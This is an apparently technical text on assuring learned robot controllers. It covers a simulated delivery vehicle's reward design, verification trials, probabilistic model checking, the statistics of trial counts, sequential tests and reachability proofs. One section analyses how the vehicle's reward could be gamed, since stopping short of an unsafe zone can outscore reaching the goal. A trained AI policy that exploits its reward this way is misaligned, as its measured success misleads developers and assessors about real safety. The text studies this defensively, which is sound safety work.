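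The simulator then supplies the training data by returning the next state for a given state and action. Imrie and colleagues apply the usual four data properties to it. The simulator is accurate if it reproduces the real vehicle's dynamics, complete if it covers the operating domain, and relevant if the simulated inputs match what the deployed vehicle would receive. Balance depends more on the training plan, which has to make the policy explore widely and return to important situations often enough. The same properties apply if developers later fine-tune the policy on a physical robot, because the test area then generates the states.

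The vehicle's training plan uses Safety-Gymnasium, a simulator for reinforcement learning research. It places the vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle at random for every episode. An episode ends when the vehicle arrives or crashes, or after 500 steps. The 500-step limit is twice what the energy supply would allow on a real mission, to encourage exploration. The developers initially planned 500 episodes, and recorded the reward, arrivals, collisions, travel times and time in unsafe zones to see whether the policy was still improving.

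The developers' internal test plan consists of 1,000 missions, again with random placement. Each mission ends when the vehicle arrives, crashes or runs out of energy. The developers then compare the average results with the requirements.

The verification team's plan started with 500 random missions, much like the developers' own tests, but added the 250 missions that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from an obstacle. The team also planned to build a mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 further missions.

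The developers have no access to this plan because, as Hawkins and colleagues argue for classifiers, developers who know a test case can always find some model that gets it right, and passing it is then weak evidence about other failures of the same kind. Similarly, if the vehicle's developers knew about the near-obstacle starts, they could add thousands of them to the training. The policy might then do well when the vehicle starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle but still handle the obstacle badly when the vehicle approaches at speed.

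The verifiers should look for realistic ways to make the controller fail. Paterson and colleagues say that verification data doesn't have to be balanced or complete, as training data does, and will tend to contain a disproportionate number of hard cases. A hidden test works for only one round. Once the verifiers report a failure near the obstacle, the developers know about the test, so the next version of the controller needs new ones.

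### The reward and what it leaves out

The developers trained the vehicle with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method suited to actions that vary continuously, such as wheel speeds. It uses two networks, the policy and a second network that estimates an action's long-term reward. Training shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

As the text of the paper describes it, the reward at each step is

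Rₜ = β(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) − pₜ,

where D is the distance to the goal, β is a constant, and the penalty p is 0.1 in an unsafe zone and 10 in a collision.

The usual way to look for reward hacking is to ask what behavior, besides good driving, the formula would reward. Shuttling back and forth earns no extra progress points, because the vehicle loses the points from each approach when it retreats. Ignoring discounting, the progress terms over a whole mission add up to β times the difference between the starting distance and the final distance, however the vehicle moved in between.

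The formula also has no bonus for reaching the goal and no penalty for time. Remaining energy isn't among the 48 inputs either, so the policy cannot take it into account, although SR1 depends on it. Suppose the goal lies just beyond an unsafe zone 0.4 metres across, and β is 1. Driving straight through earns about 0.4 for progress and loses 0.1 for every step inside the zone. If the crossing takes more than four steps, stopping in front of the zone scores better than reaching the goal.

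The internal tests are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. In the 1,000 missions, the vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time, collided 7.56% of the time, and spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. A mission can end in only three ways, so the remaining 32% or so must have run out of energy. Successful missions finished with an average of 161 units left, so they took about 89 of a possible 250 steps. The vehicles that ran out of energy had nearly three times that long, so some were probably stuck or circling rather than just slow. Imrie and colleagues don't discuss these missions, but they are by far the most common kind of failure, and an assessor would want to watch some of them.

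To guard against reward hacking, Imrie and colleagues recommend that developers treat the reward only as a sign of whether learning is working, and record its design in the development log. They also recommend that verifiers use separate measures that relate to the actual hazards, and include scenarios that could expose a hacked reward.

On average the results met all three requirements, so the developers passed the model on. SR1 required at least 600 missions to end in arrival, and 602 did.

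### Testing the vehicle and modelling it

The verification team got similar results from 500 random missions, with 60.8% reaching the goal and an average of 15.51 steps in unsafe zones.

The team then used probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a given outcome. They first reduced the system to a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Each state records the vehicle's status, its remaining energy, and its distances from the obstacle and from the unsafe zones. The status is either travelling outside an unsafe zone, travelling inside one, crashed or arrived. The probabilities came from the 5,000 extra missions. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.

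A much smaller chain, with invented numbers, shows how the calculation works. From open floor, the vehicle goes straight to the goal with probability 0.8 and ends up beside the obstacle with probability 0.2. From beside the obstacle, it crashes with probability 0.25 and gets back to open floor with probability 0.75. Let x be the chance of an eventual crash from open floor, and y the chance from beside the obstacle. Then

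x = 0.2y and y = 0.25 + 0.75x.

Solving the two equations gives x ≈ 0.059 and y ≈ 0.294. These answers account for vehicles that return to the obstacle repeatedly, and no missions had to be run to get them. A model checker solves the same kind of equations for thousands of states. The verification team used one called PRISM and wrote the requirements in a formal language for statements about probability, such as "the probability of arriving is at least 0.6".

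For the full model, PRISM calculated a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal, a 5.8% chance of a collision and an expected 17.52 steps in unsafe zones. All three figures are within the limits, and Imrie and colleagues present them as agreeing with the random tests.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks. The vehicle loses one unit of energy at every step, so no mission visits the same state of the model twice. If the team calculated its probabilities by counting moves between states, and counted energy in single units, then multiplying those probabilities along each route to the goal and adding the results gives the share of the 5,000 missions that arrived. The same is true of the other two figures. For these questions, then, the model check amounts to a larger batch of random missions run in the same simulator.

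The model is more useful for questions that the trials didn't address directly. For example, a verifier could ask how likely the vehicle is to arrive if it is beside the obstacle with half its energy gone. Imrie and colleagues suggest that a check might also show that a policy tends to stay close to objects on certain routes. It matters for such questions that the four-part state doesn't include the distance to the goal, so a vehicle about to arrive and one on the far side of the area can be in the same state. Under both AMLAS and AMLAS-RL, the team should show that the simplified model still represents the real behaviour, but Imrie and colleagues report no such check for the vehicle.

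### Why the near-obstacle tests sent the team back

The verifiers count a collision when the vehicle comes within 0.1 metres of the obstacle's position, so the vehicle started the 250 targeted missions only 0.1 to 0.2 metres from a collision. The columns below compare its results in these missions with those from the other checks.

| | Requirement | Internal tests (1,000) | Random verification (500) | Near-obstacle verification (250) | Markov model (from 5,000) |
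|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Collided | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | limit of 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |

From these starting positions the vehicle failed SR1 and SR2 but met SR3. Its collision rate was practically the same as in the developers' own random tests, so there is no clear sign that starting beside the obstacle made crashes more likely. It also missed SR1 by a small margin, arriving in 144 missions when it needed 150, and whether that gap matters depends on how many trials such a claim needs. The increase in average time in the unsafe zones, by about half, is harder to dismiss. Imrie and colleagues don't explain why starting near the obstacle should have this effect, but the vehicle may be swerving away from the obstacle and into the zones.

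The test was fair because the operating domain allows the objects to be in any unoccupied position. A mission that starts beside the obstacle is rare, but it is within that domain.

After this failure, Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3 and reconsidering all three plans, rather than returning to stage 4 to train another candidate. This makes sense because another policy trained and tested under the same plans could easily have the same weakness. Random placement presumably put the vehicle this close to the obstacle only occasionally, so the policy got little training there. The internal tests used the same random placement, and their averages hid whatever went wrong in those few missions.

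The published example ends here, without a second round, so it doesn't show that returning to stage 3 produces a vehicle that passes.

### What deployment would have involved

Because the vehicle failed verification, Imrie and colleagues could only outline a plan for stage 6. The team would test the whole delivery, including the tasks before and after the drive, and check that the goods arrive in good condition. They would also check at this stage whether the vehicle has learned to do everything in reverse.

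They would also keep a log of erroneous behaviour. A controller's log has to cover whole sequences of states and actions, because the cause of a crash may be a turn the vehicle made many steps earlier. For a classifier, it may be enough to record each wrong output. If the logged errors seemed to come from a particular kind of action, the team might add a shield, which is software that replaces the network's action with a predefined one known to be safe.

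Paterson and colleagues have since reorganized this stage around a log of assumptions about the deployed system's computer, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs. In their stop-sign example, the team repeats the verification tests on the car's own computer, where the network has to run in compressed form.

Findings from deployment can lead back to stage 1. When a team applied AMLAS to software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, hazards that the original analysis had missed came to light during use. In one, the software found the cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

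### What an assessor would question

The most serious problem is with SR2, which limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps. The hazard study considered damage to the goods on a single trip, so the limit should apply to each mission, but the team compared it with an average over all missions. Suppose that 70% of missions spend 5 steps in the zones and 30% spend 40. The average is 15.5, almost exactly what the verifiers measured in their random missions, yet 30% of missions spend twice the allowed time in the zones.

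An average above 20 proves that some missions broke the limit, so the near-obstacle failure is valid. An assessor should reject the passes, because an average within the limit doesn't show that every mission stayed within it. The remedy may be easy, because the team only has to count the missions that went over 20 unsafe steps, and the trial records probably already contain that information. The model check has the same flaw, since PRISM calculated an expected number of steps. To get the chance of going over 20, the verifiers would have to add a running count of unsafe steps to the model's state. SR2 also needs rewording, because a single bad mission violates it, and no number of trials can show that this will never happen.

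Two of the printed formulas also look wrong, though both are probably misprints. Imrie and colleagues print the reward as R = r − c, with c equal to −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 in a collision. Read literally, subtracting a negative c adds 10 points to the reward for a collision. But they call c a penalty in the surrounding text, and the trained policy avoids the obstacle in more than nine missions out of ten, which would be unlikely if collisions had earned a large bonus. An assessor could look in the project's public code repository for the sign the developers used.

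The other probable misprint affects the formal properties. The model's definition says that status 2 means the vehicle has crashed and status 3 means it has arrived. With those meanings, the properties require the probability of crashing to be at least 0.6 and the probability of arriving to be at most 0.1. The property for unsafe zones and the sentence explaining SR1 use 2 for arrival, so the two numbers were probably swapped in the definition. The reported results, with 60.4% arriving and 5.8% crashing, are close to those from the trials, which suggests that the calculation used the right states. In a real safety case, an assessor would still ask for the file that PRISM ran. AMLAS requires a written justification that the formal properties express the original requirements, and anyone writing one for these formulas would probably have noticed the swap.

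A collision rate of 7.56% in 1,000 missions would mean 75.6 collisions, so either the rate or the number of missions is slightly off. The error doesn't affect whether the vehicle met SR3.

The simulator is a bigger concern than any of the misprints. Imrie and colleagues say that Safety-Gymnasium can "perfectly" capture the vehicle's dynamics and surroundings. This is a reasonable simplification for a worked example, but the team therefore meets the data requirements for accuracy and relevance by assumption. All the results in the table depend on this assumption. If the simulated wheels grip better than real ones, the training, the internal tests, the verification missions and the Markov model are all wrong in the same direction, and their close agreement would not reveal the error.

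The simulation also gives the vehicle more information than a real laser scanner would, through separate range sensors for the obstacle, the goal and the unsafe zones. A real scanner measures the distance to solid surfaces, so it can't detect a patch of radiation or a delivery point on an empty floor. A physical vehicle would need a map or other instruments to supply the 32 readings for the goal and unsafe zones, and these would add their own errors.

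Hawkins and colleagues are more cautious about simulators. They warn that changes in friction as parts wear, and sensor noise such as laser reflections, are hard to simulate. They add that a simulator may need its own assurance process. They want teams to test on the actual robot, or with real hardware connected to a simulated world, wherever possible.

According to Imrie and colleagues, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) wrote a safety case for a reinforcement learning controller on the QCar, a physical research vehicle, but used only three of the AMLAS stages and applied them after the controller had been developed. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a different framework, SAFE-RL, and try it on three applications for small drones. Imrie and colleagues plan to train the policy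 in a simulator such as Gazebo, then repeat the delivery task with a physical robot such as the Husky, a wheeled research vehicle. They would then have to provide evidence that what the policy learned in simulation still works on the physical robot.

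## How many trials a claim about a controller needs

The simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, and it did so in 602 of the developers' 1,000 internal trials. Another 1,000 random placements would have produced a slightly different count. Imrie and colleagues compare such percentages with the limits and include no margin of error.

For k successes in n independent trials, the observed rate is p̂ = k/n. Its standard error, which is roughly how far the observed rate tends to fall from the true one, is

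SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For the internal trials, the standard error is 0.0155. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed rate, which gives a range of about 57% to 63%. If a team repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This interval includes rates below 60%, so the trials don't show that the vehicle meets the requirement. A vehicle with a true rate of 59%, which is too low, would still have about a 27% chance of reaching 600 arrivals and passing the developers' check.

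The same caution applies to the failed test. Starting near the obstacle, the vehicle arrived in 144 of 250 missions, or 57.6%, with an interval of about 51% to 64%. A vehicle with a true rate of exactly 60% would do this badly about one time in four. Imrie and colleagues write that the vehicle is unable to satisfy the requirement from these positions, but the data don't establish that for arrivals. In a safety case, an inconclusive result still counts against the claim, because the developers have to show that the requirement holds.

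To show with 95% confidence that its arrival rate is at least 60%, the vehicle would have needed about 626 arrivals in 1,000 missions. If its true rate is 60.2%, the developers would need more than 160,000 missions to have an even chance of showing that the rate is at least 60%. Training a controller that beats 60% by several percentage points would be far more practical.

The published figures don't include how much the time spent in unsafe zones varied between missions, so no one can calculate a margin of error for the average from them.

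### Exact bounds and tests without a failure

The formula above breaks down near 0% and 100%. After 20 successes in 20 trials it gives a standard error of zero, as if the test had proved the controller perfect. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, avoids this. For k failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k,

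where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate is p. At any higher rate, such a good result would happen less than 5% of the time, so the team rules those rates out. This is a one-sided bound, which suits a safety limit because only rates that are too high matter.

The bound changes one of the verdicts on the vehicle's collisions. The verifiers counted 27 collisions in 500 random missions, which puts the upper bound at about 7.4%, within the limit of 10%. Near the obstacle, they counted 19 collisions in 250 missions. The observed rate of 7.6% is within the limit, but the upper bound is about 11%, so those missions don't show that the vehicle meets its collision requirement there.

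With no failures at all, the sum shrinks to a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the bound becomes

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, give the results for small tests: 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Solving for n gives the size of test that a claim requires.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed if the plan allows one failure |
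|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A perfect score in 20 trials is weak evidence, because a controller that fails 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulation framework from Holiday Robotics, uses the same calculation to show how small failure rates compound over a run of factory jobs. Gao and colleagues give 83.2% as the lower bound on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, using a two-sided 95% interval. The one-sided 95% bound is 86.1%, so an assessor should check which kind a report uses.

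The table also doesn't show the developer's risk that a controller good enough to meet the claim will fail the test. A controller with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, half the claimed rate of one in 1,000, has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 28,000.

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues report targets of around 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for the most critical systems. By the same reasoning, demonstrating such a rate would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Simulation can shorten the search for rare failures. In importance sampling, testers run more of the disturbances that tend to cause failures, then give those results less weight to compensate. As Gao and colleagues point out, testers need to know how often each disturbance occurs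 in reality, and the estimate still depends on the simulator.

### Telling two controllers apart

Developers often need to know whether a new policy is better than an old one. This takes more trials than people tend to expect, because both success rates are uncertain. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent trials per policy is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

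In the standard formula for the number of trials needed to compare two success rates, the value 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference between equally good policies to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 353 trials for each policy, and a slightly more careful version gives the 356 that Gao and colleagues report. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so telling 60% from 65% takes about four times as many trials. With only 20 trials for each policy, rates of 60% and 70% correspond to 12 and 14 successes, a difference that chance easily produces.

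Research robots rarely get this much testing. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 that used a physical robot, 19 did not report the number of trials. Among the 39 that gave a count for each task or condition, the median was 15 and the most common count was 10. With ten trials, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests robot policies in simulation.

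Testing two policies in matched pairs can reduce the number of trials needed. Both policies run from the same starting positions, and McNemar's test then uses only the pairs in which one succeeded and the other failed, since a start easy enough for both to succeed doesn't show which is better. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 20 points, compared with roughly 90 independent trials per policy. This assumes that the policies' outcomes differ in 30% of pairs, a rate that published papers don't report.

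### Stopping early without fooling oneself

The figures so far hold only if the team fixed the number of trials in advance. In practice, results arrive one at a time, and teams may be tempted to stop when the results look good or to add trials when they are nearly good enough. Statisticians call this optional stopping. It makes the error rates wrong because each extra look at the results gives the controller another chance to pass by luck.

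Suppose a controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each trial, and its developers run 2,995 trials. They have a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If they discard each set of trials that contains a failure and start again with the same controller, the chance that at least one of ten sets has no failures rises to 40%. An assessor who sees only the set without failures would calculate a bound on the failure rate that the full evidence doesn't support.

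Choosing the best-scoring of several candidates also inflates the measured success rate. If ten candidates all have a true success rate of 58% and each is run for 1,000 trials, the highest score will be about 60.4% on average. Developers who pick a model by its internal test score should therefore expect that score to overstate the model's true success rate, which is another reason to have independent verifiers run new trials on the chosen model.

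Sequential tests are designed for checking results repeatedly as they come in. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) designed one called STEP in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* The evaluators choose a maximum number of trials and a limit on the risk of a wrong verdict, such as 5%, and STEP spreads that risk evenly over the planned trials. Before the first trial, a computer works out whether the evaluators should stop in favour of the new policy, stop in favour of the old one, or continue at each possible score. These rules keep the risk within the limit even when the two policies are equally good, which is the hardest case. In numerical simulations, STEP stayed within its limit, while an ordinary fixed-size test, repeated as the results came in, exceeded it.

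The number of trials STEP saves depends on the gap between the two policies' success rates. In a towel-folding task on a physical two-armed robot, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and STEP would have reached a verdict after 19 trials each. Raising the planned maximum from 50 to 500 delayed the verdict only to 23 trials each, so a team that might need more trials can safely set a high maximum at the start. With two policies that placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, STEP had reached no verdict after 100 trials each, as expected, since the formula above gives about 490 trials per policy for a gap that size.

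STEP reduces the number of trials needed by up to 32% compared with earlier sequential tests, not fixed-size ones. In a simulated cube-stacking task, for example, STEP needed 225 trials per policy and the best earlier method needed 329.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to graded scores, which give partial credit for how much of the task the robot completed. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running total of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials it multiplies X by

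1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets before seeing the pair's results. With ξ at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and the opposite result halves it. The test declares the new policy better when X reaches 20. If the new policy is in fact no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the evaluators look.

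Existing experiments with robot arms had planned 50 trials per task and policy on hardware and 200 in simulation. When applied to their pass/fail results, sequential tests would have saved 16–25% of the hardware trials and 25–35% of the simulated ones. With graded scores, they would have saved about 45% and 70%. In a simulated task of tipping out vegetables, STEP needed 154 trials per policy with pass/fail results, while N-SCORE needed 38 with graded ones. These percentages would have been lower if fewer trials had been planned, and the number planned for hardware was arbitrary.

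A higher average graded score shows that a policy gets further through the task, but not that it fails less often or less dangerously. A robot that carries a load most of the way and then drops it on someone could earn a good score. Developers can use graded scores to choose between candidate policies quickly, but they still have to count collisions to support a claim about collisions.

### A protocol for fair trials

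These calculations cannot correct for badly run trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) sets out a protocol for testing learned policies, based on work with physical robot arms.

The team writes detailed success criteria before the first run. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down and tip it over. Two judged the run a failure and the third a success. A better criterion would have required the robot to put the cup back on the table without tipping it over. They also recommend that someone other than the person who wrote the criteria score the runs, since a second person is more likely to notice ambiguities in the wording.

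Policies being compared should start from the same positions. Evaluators can overlay a transparent image of the earlier scene on the live camera view and move the objects to match. In one shirt-folding test, two policies had similar overall success rates of 72% and 80%, but both succeeded every time from three of the starting positions and mostly failed from another. If one policy had started from the easy positions more often by chance, it would have looked much better than the other.

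The evaluators alternate between policies within a session, without knowing which one is running. Alternating means that a change in the light affects both policies, and not knowing which is running keeps the scorer's hopes from affecting the results. The people who score the runs should not be the people who demonstrated the task, because demonstrators learn how to set up a scene so that the robot does well.

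Repeating trials later from the same starting positions can also reveal that something has changed. One of the shirt-folding policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After the laboratory was reorganised, the policy failed in all eight runs from the same positions. If its success rate were still 65%, eight failures in a row would happen about once in 4,400 sets of eight runs, so bad luck is not a reasonable explanation.

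A test report should give the number of runs and describe the failures. In one test, two policies moved an energy bar to a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. When one policy failed, it was usually because it failed to grasp the bar or dropped it early. The other always picked up the bar but sometimes moved away from the tray or put the bar down in the wrong place. If the object were heavy or hot, these failures would carry different risks, even though the success rates are almost the same.

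Abuelsamen calls this the field's reference protocol but notes that it sets no minimum number of trials, so a team can follow every step and still learn very little from ten runs. Much of the protocol is easy to apply to a simulated robot like the delivery vehicle, because software can repeat a placement exactly and score every run by the same rule.

### Combining simulated and physical trials

Simulated trials are cheap to run, so developers would like to count them towards claims about the physical robot. But pooling them with physical trials can give a meaningless success rate. Abuelsamen cites a case in which one policy succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm. The pooled rate is 53%, but the policy succeeded in 12% of the simulated trials and 94% of the physical ones.

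A sounder method uses a small set of physical trials to correct a large set of simulated ones. The team runs some missions both physically and in simulation from matched starting conditions, measures the average difference in success rate, and adjusts the success rate from the large simulated set by that amount. Suppose a vehicle succeeds in 88% of 1,000 simulated missions. In 50 further missions that the team runs both ways, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 40 times in the physical trials. The correction is minus 10 percentage points, so the combined estimate is 78%.

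How much this helps depends on how often the simulated and physical outcomes of individual missions agree. If they disagree in seven of the 50, with six successes only in simulation and one only on the floor, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 59 physical missions alone. If they disagree in 15, ten one way and five the other, the correction is still 10 points, but it varies so much from mission to mission that the team would get a better estimate from the 50 physical results alone. Abuelsamen reports that Badithela and colleagues give the same rule: combining helps only if the correction varies less than the physical results do. They needed up to a quarter fewer hardware trials when simulated and physical outcomes were closely correlated, and no fewer when the correlation was near zero.

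Developers also use simulators to rank policies, which is a weaker claim. Yang and colleagues found that their simulated benchmark ranked four policies in the same order as a benchmark on physical robots. Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. Even a reliable ranking would only identify the best policy, which might still fail too often. In their simulated tests, the best policy succeeded in 28% of trials.

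For a safety claim, the physical trials limit what the simulated ones can add. If none of the 50 physical missions includes a rare failure that the simulator misses, the correction will miss it too.

### Correlated trials and unrepresentative conditions

Every bound in this section treats the trials as independent draws from the conditions the robot will face. The delivery vehicle's simulator places the objects afresh for each mission, so independence is a fair assumption there. On physical robots, trials from the same day share the lighting, the camera position, the wear on the gripper and often the operator. In factory work, each job starts from the state the last one left, so one misplaced part can spoil several jobs in a row.

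Correlated trials provide less information than the same number of independent trials. Gao and colleagues advise calculating margins of error by resampling whole tasks, runs or sites instead of single trials, and they note that an episode of 1,000 steps counts as one trial. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of policies on a low-cost robot arm, checks for correlation by grouping trials into blocks and dividing the variation in success between blocks by the variation that chance alone would cause. Independent trials would give a ratio of 1. If the ratio is 4, then 1,000 trials provide roughly as much information as 250 independent ones, and the margin of error is twice what it would be if all 1,000 were independent.

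This check doesn't work on a failure-free test, because every block has a perfect score and the scores don't vary. The team then has to argue for independence from the way it ran the trials. Suppose it ran 3,000 clean trials as 100 repeats in each of 30 room layouts, and the layout almost entirely determines whether the robot succeeds. The test then provides little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

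Unrepresentative test conditions are a more serious problem, because extra trials don't correct for them. If the robot always crashes on wet floors, 1% of real missions take place on one, and the test floor is always dry, the team can run 3,000 trials without a failure and report a failure rate below one in a thousand. The true rate is at least 1%, ten times higher. Another 30,000 trials on the dry floor would only tighten the bound on the dry-floor failure rate.

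Some of the conditions that matter are not obvious. In Yang and colleagues' simulated tests on two simple tasks, their best policy succeeded in at least 90% of trials under every lighting change they tried, but its success rate fell to 60% when they moved the camera on the robot's wrist. A team that varied only the lighting would not have learned that a knocked camera could cause so many failures.

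The delivery vehicle's 60.2% is likewise an average over uniformly random placements. In a warehouse where the loading point is next to a pillar, every mission would start close to an obstacle, so the 250 near-obstacle missions would be a better guide, although they are fewer. The team can report a separate rate for each important condition and weight the rates by how often each condition occurs in the operating domain, but each rate needs enough trials of its own.

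## Proofs, model checking and runtime monitors as evidence

A proof can cover conditions that nobody thought to test, but it applies to a mathematical description of the robot, and someone still has to show that the description matches the robot.

### What a proof covers

A proof about a controller shows that a property holds for a given model of the robot and its surroundings, range of starting states and time horizon. For example, an annual competition for proof tools includes a simulated car whose neural network controls its speed as it follows another car, which suddenly brakes. The property is that the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The model consists of equations of motion for both cars, with a fixed braking command for the one ahead. The gap starts at 79 to 100 metres, the following car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second,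 and the horizon is five seconds. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that all four competing tools proved the property, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds of computing time.

This result doesn't extend to the sixth second, to harder braking by the car ahead, or to a starting speed of 25 metres per second. People often drop these limits when they shorten the result to "the controller is verified", so an assurance case should state all four parts next to the claim.

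*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* distinguishes proofs about a network alone from proofs about the network in a closed loop with the machine it controls. A proof about the network alone might show that it always brakes when the gap is under 20 metres, but the car could still crash because braking at 20 metres may be too late. A claim about collisions therefore needs a proof about the closed loop.

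### Following the robot round the loop

Reachability analysis calculates all the states the robot could be in after each step, then checks whether any of them breaks the property.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall. Once a second, its network reads the distance d in metres and sets the speed for the next second. To keep the arithmetic short, the network has a single artificial neuron:

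speed = max(0, 0.5d − 1).

The robot slows as it approaches and never drives closer than 2 metres. It starts 4 to 6 metres from the wall, the horizon is three seconds, and the property is that it never touches the wall. In the model, the new distance is the old distance minus the speed. The simplest analysis goes as follows:

1. Bound the network's output. For distances of 4 to 6 metres, the speed is between 1 and 2 metres per second.
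2. Move the robot. The smallest new distance is 4 − 2 = 2 metres, and the largest is 6 − 1 = 5 metres.
3. Compare the result with the property. The range from 2 to 5 metres doesn't include the wall, so the first second is safe.
4. Repeat from the new range. After two seconds the range is 0.5 to 5 metres, and after three it is −1 to 5 metres.

The last range includes the wall, so the analysis has failed to prove the property. It hasn't found a crash either, so the correct verdict is "unknown". The error began in step 2, which combined the nearest starting point with the highest speed, although the network sets that speed only at the farthest starting point. The error then grew with each pass round the loop.

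Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use a quick method of this kind by default and a slower, symbolic one where the quick one fails. The symbolic method tracks how the speed depends on the distance d. As long as d is at least 2, the new distance is d − (0.5d − 1), or 0.5d + 1. The successive ranges for the distance are then 3 to 4 metres, 2.5 to 3 metres and 2.25 to 2.5 metres, and the proof succeeds.

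A larger network rarely reduces to one formula, because some neurons are on for part of the input range and off for the rest. Verification tools bound the output of each such neuron between two straight lines, or split the range into pieces and analyse each one.

In the wall example, if the robot is between 2 and 6 metres from the wall, its next distance is between 2 and 4 metres, so a robot that starts in the 2-to-6 range never leaves it. Engineers call such a range an invariant set, and a proof based on one is stronger because it isn't limited to a time horizon.

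### How large a controller the tools can handle

The networks in the 2026 competition had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. No controller in the competition had more than 12 inputs, while the delivery vehicle's controller has 48.

Network size is only part of what makes a proof difficult. One task was to prove that a simulated quadrotor, with 12 state variables and a network of 192 neurons, settles at the right height within five seconds. One tool needed 33 seconds. Another split the starting states into 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes, and a third managed the proof only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower. No tool could prove that a simulated spacecraft keeps to its speed limit while docking. The spacecraft's motion and controller are fairly simple, so Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the speed limit, which varies nonlinearly with distance.

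Developers can train a controller so that it is easier to verify. For a simulated robot that drives round an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network. It took about two seconds to verify a network of the same size trained on ranges of states instead of single points.

Akinwande and colleagues tested their own tool on versions of these tasks in which time advances in steps. It produced results for 10 of 12 tasks, more than any tool they compared it with, but it also failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft.

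Akinwande and colleagues then tried a harder case, a simulated car that brakes for a stopped obstacle using camera images. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Simulations showed failures in 3,463 cells, proofs established that 2,669 were safe, and 3,868 remained undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of the undecided cells, which left 2,752, more than a quarter of the total, with neither a proof of safety nor a known failure. Of the cells they settled, 1,105 required no analysis of the network, because drag alone would stop the car in time. Analysing the network settled only the other 11.

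### Checking the software around the network

Proof is much easier for the handwritten software around a learned controller. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, by Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, applies it to a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A safety wrapper sits between the navigation software and the motors. In Patrol mode, the robot drives at full speed. Above one radiation threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution mode and slows the robot. Above a second threshold, it switches to Emergency Retrieval mode, and the robot halts and waits for recovery. The robot ignores operator commands in both Caution and Emergency Retrieval modes.

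The team drew the software as state machines in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and checked it with FDR4, a tool that explores every possible sequence of events. The untimed model of the wrapper has only 209 states and 415 transitions, so FDR4 can easily search all of it. The check confirmed that the wrapper never gets stuck and always responds the same way to the same events.

Another requirement is that the right speed command follows each radiation reading. This check detects only wrong commands, so a wrapper that sent no command would also pass. The result that the wrapper never gets stuck rules this out, because the command to stop is the only event the requirement allows after a critical reading.

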